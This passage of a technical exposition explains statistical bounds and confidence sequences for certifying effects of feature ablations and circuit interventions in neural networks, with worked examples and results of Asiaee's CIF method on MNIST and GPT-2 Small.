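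4. The product is then at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ makes this smallest and gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

The same bound holds for averages that are too low. Adding the two and setting the total to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\bar{Y} - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Asiaee proposes this interval for intervention studies with a fixed budget. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the half-width is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval for the legal-text feature is 3% ± 4.3 points, or 0 to 7.3% after cutting off the impossible negative values. The interval includes zero, but the true rate can't be zero because ablation changed the top token for 30 of the prompts.

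The slack comes from step 3, which allows for a variance of $1/4$, the variance of a fair coin. A score that equals 1 on 3% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a variance of $0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 0.029$, almost nine times smaller. Its sample average fluctuates about a third as much, but Hoeffding's bound has the same width in both cases.

### The exact binomial interval

For a 0-or-1 score, the number of flips in $n$ independent prompts has a binomial distribution, and $\theta$ determines its variance. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this distribution directly. If $k$ prompts score 1, its upper limit $\theta_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer flips would have probability $\delta/2$, and its lower limit $\theta_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

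$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} \theta_U^{\,j} (1-\theta_U)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \theta_L^{\,j} (1-\theta_L)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2} .$$

Both limits are quantiles of beta distributions, which standard software computes in one line. For 30 flips in 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval is about 2.0% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 4.3%, only about 1 in 40 samples of this size would contain 30 or fewer flips.

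The 50 prompts on which the feature fired are a random sample of firing prompts, so the researcher can apply the same method to them. With 30 flips among 50, the interval is 45 to 74%. This is much wider in percentage points than the interval for all prompts, because it uses a twentieth of the prompts and because a rate of 60% has a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum. But it is narrower relative to its estimate. Its upper limit is 23% above the estimate of 60%, while the upper limit for all prompts, 4.3%, is over 40% above the estimate of 3%.

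The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for every $\theta$ and every $n$. This makes it somewhat wider than necessary, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays between 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval from a uniform prior. In their simulations, both had close to the nominal coverage even in small samples. However, they drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and good average coverage does not rule out poor coverage at particular rates, such as the near-zero rates common for single features. The choice hardly matters for the running example, since the Wilson interval is 2.1 to 4.3%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the safer choice when a claim uses the word "guarantee".

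The more familiar interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws are approximately normally distributed. The bootstrap, also popular and also approximate, redraws prompts from the sample thousands of times and uses the spread of the resulting averages. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 test questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the central limit theorem for language model tests and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases, but his advice is meant for large test sets.

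The approximation requires a fair number of flips as well as a large number of prompts, so it can fail when effects are rare. With a true rate of 3% and 50 prompts, 22% of samples contain no flips. For those samples, both approximate intervals shrink to the single point zero and miss the true rate.

### What the interval says about one user's prompt

If the researcher repeated the study many times, at least 95% of the intervals computed by the exact method would contain $\theta$. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often misread this as a 95% probability that $\theta$ lies in one particular interval. Such a probability requires a prior distribution for $\theta$, which only the Bayesian interval uses.

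The interval is even less informative about an individual prompt. Judging from the data, before a user's question arrives, the chance that ablation will change its top token is at most 4.3%. Once the question arrives, the researcher can check whether the feature fires. If it does, the relevant interval is 45 to 74% instead. Even among firing prompts, the researcher can't use the interval to tell which questions about a lease would get a different top token.

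### Bounds for graded scores

The exact interval does not apply to a score that can take values between 0 and 1, such as the total variation distance between the next-token distributions. Hoeffding's inequality does, but it ignores the variance, which is often tiny when most prompts score near zero. Bennett's inequality makes use of a small variance, but the researcher has to know its true value. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance $V_n$. For independent scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

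$$\theta \leq \bar{Y} + \sqrt{\frac{2 V_n \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The sample variance can be too low by chance, so the proof must allow for errors in both the variance and the average. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, this is why the formula has $\ln(2/\delta)$ where a one-sided Hoeffding bound has $\ln(1/\delta)$. For a two-sided interval, the researcher applies the bound in each direction with $\delta/2$.

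If the variance is zero, only the last term remains, and it shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a small sample, however, that term is large. The three methods give these 95% intervals for the running example:

| Method | 30 flips in 1,000 prompts | 30 flips in 50 firing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 7.3% | 41 to 79% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.0 to 4.3% | 45 to 74% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.4 to 5.6% | 18 to 100% |

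With 50 prompts and nearly maximal variance, the empirical Bernstein interval is more than twice as wide as Hoeffding's, before any capping at 100%. The researcher should choose the method before seeing the scores, because picking the narrowest of several intervals afterwards weakens the stated confidence guarantee. The empirical Bernstein bound works best for graded scores in large samples. For example, if the total variation distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 across 10,000 prompts, the empirical Bernstein half-width is about 0.0025, compared with 0.0136 for Hoeffding.

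A low average already limits the variance, which offers another way to a tighter bound. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $\theta$ has a variance of at most $\theta(1-\theta)$, and only a 0-or-1 score reaches this maximum. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, use a test that exploits this. To show that $\theta$ is no higher than some limit $a$, they compute a p-value for the opposite hypothesis, that $\theta$ exceeds $a$. When $\bar{Y} \leq a$, it is

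$$p = \min\left( e^{-n\, h(\bar{Y},\, a)},\;\; e \cdot \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, a) \leq \lceil n\bar{Y} \rceil\big) \right), \qquad h(u, v) = u \ln\frac{u}{v} + (1-u) \ln\frac{1-u}{1-v} .$$

The first term is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, and the second compares the scores with a binomial count, which introduces a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. For 1,000 graded scores that average 0.03 and a limit of 0.05, the terms are about 0.0076 and 0.0035. The researcher can then claim with well over 95% confidence that the average effect is at most 0.05. The one-sided Hoeffding limit for the same data is 0.069, too high to support this claim.

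### How many prompts to test

Solving Hoeffding's bound for $n$ gives the number of prompts that guarantees a half-width of $\varepsilon$, whatever the scores turn out to be:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 95% confidence, this is 4,612 prompts. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to only 6,623, but halving the half-width to 0.01 at 95% confidence increases it to 18,445.

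For a 0-or-1 score, the exact interval needs fewer prompts. A half-width of 2 points takes roughly 350 prompts if the true rate is about 3%, but about 2,450 if it is near 50%. The researcher can roughly estimate the rate beforehand from a small pilot sample, kept separate from the main one.

Estimating the rate among *firing* prompts to the same half-width requires 4,612 firing prompts under Hoeffding's inequality. If the feature fires on 5% of prompts, that means running about 92,000 prompts in total, but only the firing prompts need a second run with the ablation.

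A researcher who wants to certify an upper limit on a rate should choose the sample size for that purpose. Suppose the true rate is 3% and the researcher hopes to show that it is below 5%. With 700 prompts, a one-sided exact bound at 95% confidence succeeds in more than 80% of studies. Hoeffding's bound needs around 4,700 prompts for the same chance of success. With either bound, a failure to certify the limit may only mean that the sample was too small.

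Steering studies often compare how frequently a behaviour occurs with and without the edit. If the researcher runs both versions on each prompt, the difference between the two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as that of a single score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's half-width therefore doubles to 8.6 points at 1,000 prompts, and keeping it at 2 points takes four times as many prompts. The variance usually falls, because a prompt that elicits the behaviour in one run tends to elicit it in the other, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. A variance-sensitive bound can make use of the lower variance once the difference is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

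### Prompts that come in groups

Interpretability studies violate the independence condition most easily. A researcher might fill in each of 20 templates, such as "Under the terms of the lease, the tenant must …", 50 times and count 1,000 observations, or score 500 token positions in each of 100 documents and count 50,000. Hoeffding's formula with $n = 50{,}000$ gives a half-width of 0.6 points. If the scores within each document are nearly identical, the study has only about 100 independent observations, and the correct half-width is 13.6 points.

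Miller corrects the standard error for such groups, or clusters. He adds the products of deviations for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} (Y_{i,c} - \bar{Y})(Y_{j,c} - \bar{Y}) ,$$

where $c$ runs over clusters. When the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. When they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

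Most real data lie in between. Miller computed both standard errors for tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. For equal clusters of size $m$ whose scores have correlation $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates, 50 from each, are equivalent to about 93 independent prompts. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements such corrections for tables of scored test items.

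The corrected standard error still relies on the central limit theorem, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations the resulting intervals covered the truth too rarely when there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried, and the data were generated from that same model. A cruder method that keeps the coverage guarantee is to average the scores within each cluster and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those averages, which lie between 0 and 1. With 20 templates, the interval is valid, but its half-width of 30 points makes it nearly useless. Writing more templates is better than filling in each one more often.

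This treats the templates as a random sample from a larger population. If the claim concerns only these 20 templates, and each prompt is an independent random filling of one of them, the scores are independent. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require them to have the same distribution, so all 1,000 can be used as independent observations, and the half-width is 4.3 points. But the interval then applies only to new fillings of the same templates.

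Several texts sampled from one prompt also form a cluster. If the researcher averages $K$ texts for each of $n$ prompts, Miller splits the variance of the overall average into

$$\frac{1}{n}\left( \mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K} \right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt's expected score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between texts from the same prompt. More texts shrink only the second part. In his example, prompts vary evenly from "never" to "always", which makes $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = 1/6$. Four texts per prompt then halve the variance, and no number of texts can reduce it by more than two thirds. With a budget of 1,000 texts, one text from each of 1,000 prompts gives half the variance of four texts from each of 250.

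Lowering the sampling temperature also removes the noise between texts, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average. An interval computed at temperature 0 does not apply to a product that runs at temperature 1.

### Clipped log-probabilities

None of these bounds applies to unclipped changes in log-probability, and no better formula can fix this. As an extreme example, suppose an ablation changes a log-probability by 1,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and by nothing on the rest. The average change is 0.1, but a researcher who tests 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing only zeros. If the rare change were a million instead, the average would be 100, and the chance of seeing only zeros would still be 90%. A sample of zeros is therefore compatible with an average of any size. For unbounded scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the central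 limit theorem, which gives guarantees that are approximately valid in large samples.

The researcher can instead assume something about how quickly large changes become rare, or clip the score at a maximum. Asiaee thinks clipping is often acceptable, since extreme values may come from interventions that push the model into states it never normally reaches. This is plausible for strong steering but less convincing for zero-ablation on ordinary prompts, where an extreme change may be what safety researchers are looking for.

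Clipping the size of a change never raises the score, so a lower limit for the clipped average is also a valid lower limit for the unclipped one. The same is not true of an upper limit, which is usually the one that provides reassurance. A higher clipping level also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.21 units of log-probability for a maximum of 5, and 0.86 for a maximum of 20. A researcher who clips at 5 can recover some of the lost information by also reporting the share of prompts that exceed 5. That share is the average of a 0-or-1 score, so it has an exact interval. The researcher should choose the maximum and decide to report the share before seeing the data.

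### Errors of a judge model

A judge's mistakes can make a true rate of 5% for legal advice look like 7.4%, and an interval for the judged rate inherits the distortion. To correct for it, suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of the texts with legal advice and a share $f$ of the texts without it. The judged rate $q$ and the true rate $\theta$ then satisfy

$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f} .$$

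The researcher also has to estimate $s$ and $f$. Suppose the judge flags 74 of 1,000 steered texts, which gives an exact interval of 5.9 to 9.2% for the judged rate. To check the judge, people label 300 other steered texts. The judge flags 90 of the 100 that contain legal advice and 6 of the 200 that do not. If the researcher divides the 5% chance of error equally among the three rates and combines their exact limits, the interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 11%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. The results on the 200 texts without legal advice are compatible with a false-positive rate of 7%, at which false positives alone could explain the 74 flags.

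Judging more texts would not help much, because the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy would remain. People could instead read all 74 flagged texts to count the false positives, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to bound how many cases the judge missed. The labelled texts also have to be steered outputs like those in the study, because steering can make a model's writing repetitive or odd, and a judge that is accurate on normal text may make more mistakes on such writing.

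## Monitoring results and searching for failures

A fixed-sample interval is valid only if the researcher computes it once, after the planned number of prompts. Many researchers watch the scores as they arrive and stop when the result looks convincing. Suppose ablating the legal-text feature changes the top token on 5% of prompts, and a researcher who hopes to show that the rate is lower computes a new interval after every 100 prompts. The running average varies around 5%, and each look is another chance to find it unusually low. If the averages are normally distributed, 95% intervals computed at ten equally spaced looks miss the true value at least once in about 19% of studies.

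Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that someone who keeps testing without limit until a p-value falls below its threshold will eventually find an effect where none exists. Even with 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate can more than double. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey experiments, simulates experiments with no true effect, with a test after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, whereas p-values designed for monitoring kept the rate below 5%.

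Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) for researchers who work this way. It replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \geq 1\right) \geq 1 - \delta .$$

Since all the intervals contain $\theta$ simultaneously with this probability, the researcher can stop at any point and for any reason. Conversely, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that a series of intervals that is valid under every stopping rule must be valid at all times simultaneously.

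### Spending the error probability

The simplest confidence sequence in CIF divides the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes. At sample size $n$, it uses Hoeffding's inequality with a smaller error probability $\delta_n$:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}} .$$

The chance that the interval $\bar{Y}_n \pm b_n$ ever misses $\theta$ is at most the sum of the $\delta_n$, which equals $\delta$ because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$.

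At 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, $\delta_n$ is about three in a hundred million, and the half-width is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a fixed sample. The interval for the legal-text feature grows from 0–7.3% to 0–12.5%. Much of this extra width is avoidable. The sum treats a miss at 999 prompts and a miss at 1,000 as separate events, although the two averages are almost identical. Howard and colleagues make use of the overlap. For scores between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives the half-width

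$$0.85 \sqrt{\frac{\ln \ln(2n) + 0.72 \ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

which is 0.065 at 1,000 prompts.

A researcher who plans just ten looks at the data, at sample sizes chosen beforehand, doesn't need a confidence sequence. They can compute an exact binomial interval with 99.5% confidence at each look, which keeps the chance that any of the ten misses the true rate to at most 5%. After 1,000 prompts with 30 flips, that interval is 1.7 to 4.8%, slightly wider than the 2.0 to 4.3% for a single look.

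### Betting against a candidate value

CIF's other confidence sequence comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For every candidate value $m$ of the average effect, the researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that $m$ is wrong. Before each prompt, the researcher chooses a bet $\lambda_t$, which may depend on all earlier scores but not on the next one. After $n$ prompts the capital is

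$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\right) .$$

A positive $\lambda_t$ makes money when the score is above $m$, and a negative one when it is below. Limits on the size of the bet keep the capital from going negative. The confidence set contains every candidate $m$ for which the capital $K_n(m)$ is still below $1/\delta$. At 95% confidence, a candidate drops out when its capital reaches 20.

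This works because of Ville's inequality, by which the capital in a fair game ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The proof is short:

1. If $m$ is the true average, $Y_t - m$ averages zero given the past. No bet can then make or lose money on average, so the expected capital stays at 1.
2. Suppose the researcher stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $1/\delta$. This is also a legitimate betting strategy, so its expected capital after $N$ prompts is still 1.
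3. By Markov's inequality, its capital after $N$ prompts is at least $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With the stopping rule in place, this happens exactly when the original capital reached $1/\delta$ at some point in the first $N$ prompts.
4. The bound is the same for every $N$, so it also holds with no limit on the number of prompts.

The confidence sequence excludes the true $\theta$ only if the wealth in the game against $\theta$ reaches $1/\delta$, so the researcher doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among candidate values or sample sizes. A poor betting strategy widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The scores don't have to be independent, provided each one has mean $\theta$ given the earlier ones. Scoring fifty fillings of one template in a row violates this condition, because the first few scores help predict the rest.

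For a 0-or-1 score, a simple strategy is to base each bet on the flips seen so far. After $t$ prompts with $k$ flips, the estimated flip rate is $\hat{p} = (k+1)/(t+2)$, and the bet against a candidate rate $m$ is $\lambda = (\hat{p} - m)/(m(1-m))$. A flip multiplies the capital by $\hat{p}/m$, and an unchanged token multiplies it by $(1-\hat{p})/(1-m)$. If the true rate is $m$, the average multiplier is $m \cdot \hat{p}/m + (1-m)(1-\hat{p})/(1-m) = 1$, so the bet is fair. After 1,000 prompts with 30 flips, the capital against a candidate rate of 8% is about 44 million, which rules out that rate, while the capital against 5% is only 1.8, too little to rule it out.

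| Interval at 95% confidence | Looks allowed | 30 flips in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | One | 2.0 to 4.3% |
| Exact binomial, error split ten ways | Ten, planned | 1.7 to 4.8% |
| Error spending | Unlimited | 0 to 12.5% |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | Unlimited | 0 to 9.5% |
| Betting | Unlimited | 1.4 to 5.5% |

The betting interval is less than twice as wide as the exact one. This is consistent with Howard and colleagues' finding that intervals allowing unlimited monitoring can be less than twice as wide as the usual ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

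Asiaee instead uses the Online Newton Step, which also works for graded scores. After each score, it shifts the bet in the direction that would have made more money, and the shifts get smaller as evidence accumulates. It never bets more than $\lambda = 1/2$ in either direction.

### When to stop

CIF's stopping rule uses only one end of the interval. To certify that an effect is at most $\theta_0$, the researcher continues until the upper limit falls to $\theta_0$. To certify that it is at least $\theta_0$, the researcher continues until the lower limit rises to $\theta_0$. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified".

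Suppose a researcher wants to certify that ablation changes the top token on at most 5% of prompts, and it keeps changing on 3% of them. Error spending needs about 31,000 prompts, and the simple betting strategy about 1,540. A fixed sample of 700 would succeed in more than 80% of studies, so monitoring still requires more prompts in this case. However, a researcher who monitors can continue after 700 prompts if the result is unclear, or stop much earlier if the true rate is close to zero.

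The guarantee covers the decision to stop, but not a decision to change the score or switch to another feature after seeing the results.

### Certifying reduced networks on MNIST

Asiaee tested CIF on simplified networks and circuits, not on dictionary features. The first experiment tested whether a reduced network responds to changes in its internal values as the original does. The original was a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST with over 98% accuracy and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee built smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of those units, using four methods: "hard" pruning, which sets the removed units to zero; merging units with learned linear maps plus an offset; removing the units whose activations varied least; and removing units at random.

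Each trial takes two images and runs the first through both networks. With probability $p$, each retained coordinate takes its value from the second image instead, with a corresponding swap in the original network. The score is 1 if the two networks then predict different digits. Fidelity is 1 minus the average score.

With $p = 0.5$ and 5,000 trials per network, no reduced network came close to a fidelity of 0.90. The best, which kept the 256 most variable units, had an estimated fidelity of 0.689, with an error-spending half-width of 0.046. Hard pruning had a fidelity of about 0.10, roughly the same as guessing among ten digits.

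With the milder $p = 0.1$, several networks could be certified within the limit of 10,000 trials:

| Reduced network | Estimated fidelity | Trials to certify 0.90, error spending | Trials to certify 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable units | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged to 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Merged to 128 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| 256 random units | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
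| Merged to 64 | 0.929 | not certified | 1,813 |
| 128 most variable units | 0.917 | not certified | 4,725 |

Certifying 0.95 for the first two networks took 6,888 and 9,849 trials with error spending, but 252 and 342 with betting. In every case here where both methods succeeded, betting needed 13 to 29 times fewer trials, consistent with the 10- to 30-fold saving Asiaee reports overall.

Part of this reduction in trials comes from the comparison with error spending, which is an inefficient baseline. For an observed fidelity of 0.99, Howard and colleagues' formula would certify 0.90 after about 520 trials, less than half as many as error spending requires. The rest comes from the low variance of scores that are almost always 0, so the reduction would be smaller for an effect near 50%, such as the flip rate on firing prompts.

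The figure of 64 trials also depends on the cap on bets. If the networks never disagree, a bet of 1/2 against a disagreement rate of 10% multiplies the capital by 1.05 per trial, so the capital reaches 20 after 62 trials. The unreduced network, a perfect copy of the original, also needed 64 trials. The reduced network with 256 units presumably matched it because it had no disagreements in its first 64 trials. The chance of that is about one half if the disagreement rate is 1%.

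Comparing two methods requires an interval for their difference, and Asiaee recommends running both on the same trials. At $p = 0.5$ and 256 units, disagreements were 3.3 percentage points less frequent with merging than with random removal. The error-spending interval had a half-width of 6.7 points, so it included zero and did not support ranking the two methods. The betting interval, which is also valid, had a half-width of 1.6 points, so it excluded zero and supported a difference.

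Asiaee also tested coverage under deliberate peeking, in 500 runs of up to 2,000 trials each. The evaluator checked the interval every 10 trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a preset value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the error-spending intervals contained it in every run.

### Certifying circuits in GPT-2 Small

The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Asiaee measured how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, on the original sentence and on a corrupted version. The intervention runs the model on the corrupted sentence but replaces the activations of a chosen set of attention heads, called the circuit, with those from the original. The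 final score is the fraction of the difference lost through corruption that the intervention recovers, clipped to between 0 and 1.

Five circuits of different sizes all recovered about 96 to 97% on average:

| Attention heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
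| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Error spending certified 0.90 for only the three largest circuits within the budget of 2,000 prompts, and it needed 1,875 to 1,973 prompts to do so. It did not certify 0.95 for any circuit.

At 2,000 prompts, the half-widths were about 0.070 for error spending, which is too wide to support any ranking of the circuits, and 0.005 for betting. The betting intervals for 7 and 13 heads no longer overlap, but those for 3 and 7 heads do, so it remains unclear whether the 7-head circuit recovers less than the 3-head one. The certified values hold for sentences of this form and for the clipped score, which counts a circuit that overshoots the original difference as a perfect recovery.

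The same statistics apply to ablating a feature, where the ablation is the only intervention and the score is whether the top token changes. To claim that removing the feature seldom matters, the researcher certifies an upper limit on the rate of changes across all prompts, and to claim that the model relies on the feature where it is active, a lower limit across the prompts where it fires. If the top token changes on 30 of 50 firing prompts, the simple betting strategy gives an interval of 38 to 79% for that rate, compared with 45 to 74% for a fixed sample. The savings on MNIST and GPT-2 may not carry over, because they depend on how much the scores vary.

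### Sampling more of what fails

Once failures appear, a researcher will want to test more cases like them. Averaging those results as if they were ordinary ones would overstate the effect. CIF corrects this with importance weights. At step $t$, the researcher chooses any distribution $\tilde{q}_t$ over interventions, based on the results so far, and mixes it with the target distribution $\Pi$:

$$q_t = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\, \tilde{q}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} \leq \frac{1}{1 - \alpha} .$$

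The researcher draws the intervention $I_t$ from $q_t$ and multiplies its score by $w_t$. If an intervention is five times as likely under $q_t$ as under $\Pi$, its weight is one fifth, so the weighted scores still average $\theta$. Under the mixture, every intervention keeps at least $1 - \alpha$ of its original probability, which limits how large the weights can get.

For example, suppose a claim averages over ten equally likely steering strengths. The strongest changes the top token on 50% of prompts and each of the others on 2%, so $\theta$ is 6.8%. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\tilde{q}_t$ concentrated entirely on the strongest, the researcher tests that strength 37% of the time. The unweighted average rate of top-token changes would then be about 20%. Weighting results from the strongest by 0.27 and results from the others by 1.43 brings the average back to 6.8%.

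The weighted scores can now be as large as $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the error-spending half-width grows by the same factor, from 9.5 to 13.6 points at 1,000 prompts. For a betting sequence, Asiaee divides the weighted scores by their maximum, bets on the result and scales the interval back up. The width then depends on how much the weighted scores actually vary.

In the MNIST experiments, adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of trials needed for certification. Asiaee compared independent sampling with a fixed proposal that favoured units with large outgoing weights and with a proposal that learned from past disagreements, using five random seeds and $\alpha = 0.3$. Certifying that a poor network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 trials with independent sampling, 201 with the fixed proposal and 118 with the learning one. Certifying that a borderline network's fidelity was at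 least 0.90 took medians of 1,217, 1,708 and 3,800 trials, respectively. Asiaee considers adaptive sampling more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it measured how many trials certification took and not how many failures each sampler found.

### Adapting the prompts for one feature

CIF's theorem on adaptive sampling lets the researcher adapt only the interventions, because it assumes that each prompt is drawn independently from the reference distribution $\mathcal{D}$. When the claim is about ablating one feature, $\Pi$ contains a single intervention, every weight is 1, and there is nothing to adapt. If a researcher notices that the flips cluster in questions about leases and starts choosing more such questions, the theorem no longer applies.

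The same weighting would work for prompts if the researcher knew each prompt's probability under $\mathcal{D}$ and under the new sampling rule, but nobody can write down the probability under $\mathcal{D}$ of a real user's question. The researcher can avoid this problem by collecting $N$ prompts in advance and defining the target as the plain average over them. Each prompt then has weight $1/N$ in that average, and the researcher sets all the sampling probabilities.

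Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a betting sequence for this situation, in which an auditor estimates what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. For the pool of prompts, it works as follows:

1. Before step $t$, choose a probability $q_t(i)$ for every prompt not yet tested, using any of the earlier results. No remaining prompt may have probability zero.
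2. Draw a prompt $I_t$, run the ablation and compute $Z_t = Y(I_t) / \left(N q_t(I_t)\right)$.
3. For each candidate pool average $m$, subtract what the tested prompts have already contributed: $\mu_t(m) = m - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j<t} Y(I_j)$.
4. Bet on $Z_t - \mu_t(m)$. If $m$ is the true pool average, this difference averages zero, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality applies.

Drawing prompts in proportion to their scores would be ideal, because it would make $Z_t$ constant. The scores are unknown, so Shekhar and colleagues use predictions of them. Sampling purely in proportion to the predictions is safe only if their relative errors are small. With 0-or-1 scores, a flip on a prompt whose predicted score is near zero would make $Z_t$ very large. Mixing in uniform sampling of the remaining prompts, with a share of $1 - \alpha$, again limits $Z_t$ to $1/(1-\alpha)$. Alternatively, the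 researcher can leave the sampling unchanged and use the predictions to cancel part of the noise in $Z_t$. In simulated audits of 200 transactions, this greatly reduced the number of checks when the predictions were good, and the method learned to ignore poor predictions.

Zero-ablating a feature can't change the next token on prompts where the feature doesn't fire. Suppose the pool has 20,000 prompts, and running the model normally shows that the feature fires on 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 score exactly 0 for the next token, so the researcher needs to sample only from the 1,000. An uncertainty of 10 percentage points in their flip rate becomes only half a point in the pool average. If the researcher samples uniformly from the 1,000, *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives intervals that account for how many remain untested. After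 all 1,000 ablations, the researcher knows the pool average exactly.

To make a claim about future users, the researcher also has to generalize from the pool to $\mathcal{D}$. If the pool is itself an independent sample from $\mathcal{D}$, the researcher can split the 5% error evenly between the pool's confidence sequence and Hoeffding's inequality for the pool. With 20,000 prompts in the pool, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1 percentage point on each side. If the researcher filled the pool by searching for prompts about leases, no weighting within the pool can turn its average into an estimate for users in general.

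## Choosing features and steering strengths without invalidating the bound

The intervals so far are for a feature that the researcher chose without looking at the held-out scores. But researchers usually ablate many features and report the most striking ones. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and ablating any one changes the top token on exactly 3% of prompts. A researcher ablates each feature on the same 1,000 prompts. The number of changes varies around 30 by chance, and if it varied independently from feature to feature, the highest count would typically be about 53. The ordinary 95% interval for that feature is 4.0 to 6.9%, which excludes the true rate of 3%. The lowest count would be about 11, so someone looking for a feature safe to remove would report a rate of 1.1%.

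This selection bias is also known as the winner's curse. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds it largest when samples are small, data are noisy and candidates are nearly tied, and negligible when one candidate is clearly ahead. A feature that changes the top token on 60% of prompts would therefore need little correction, but a ranking of features with rates around 3% is mostly noise. One can estimate the bias by resampling the data and then subtract it, but some of these corrections overshoot when candidates are nearly tied. A guarantee requires either testing the selected feature on fresh prompts or widening the interval.

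### Fresh prompts after selection

The researcher can fix the chosen feature, draw 1,000 new prompts and compute the usual interval from those alone. The interval is valid however the researcher chose the feature, because the new scores had no influence on the choice. In the example above, the feature with 53 changes would have about 30 on the new prompts.

The selection rule can be as complex as the researcher likes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) trains a regression to predict which features will steer consistently with few side effects. It then uses new text to test the features with the highest and lowest predictions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring the features and 20% for testing the selected ones by ablation.

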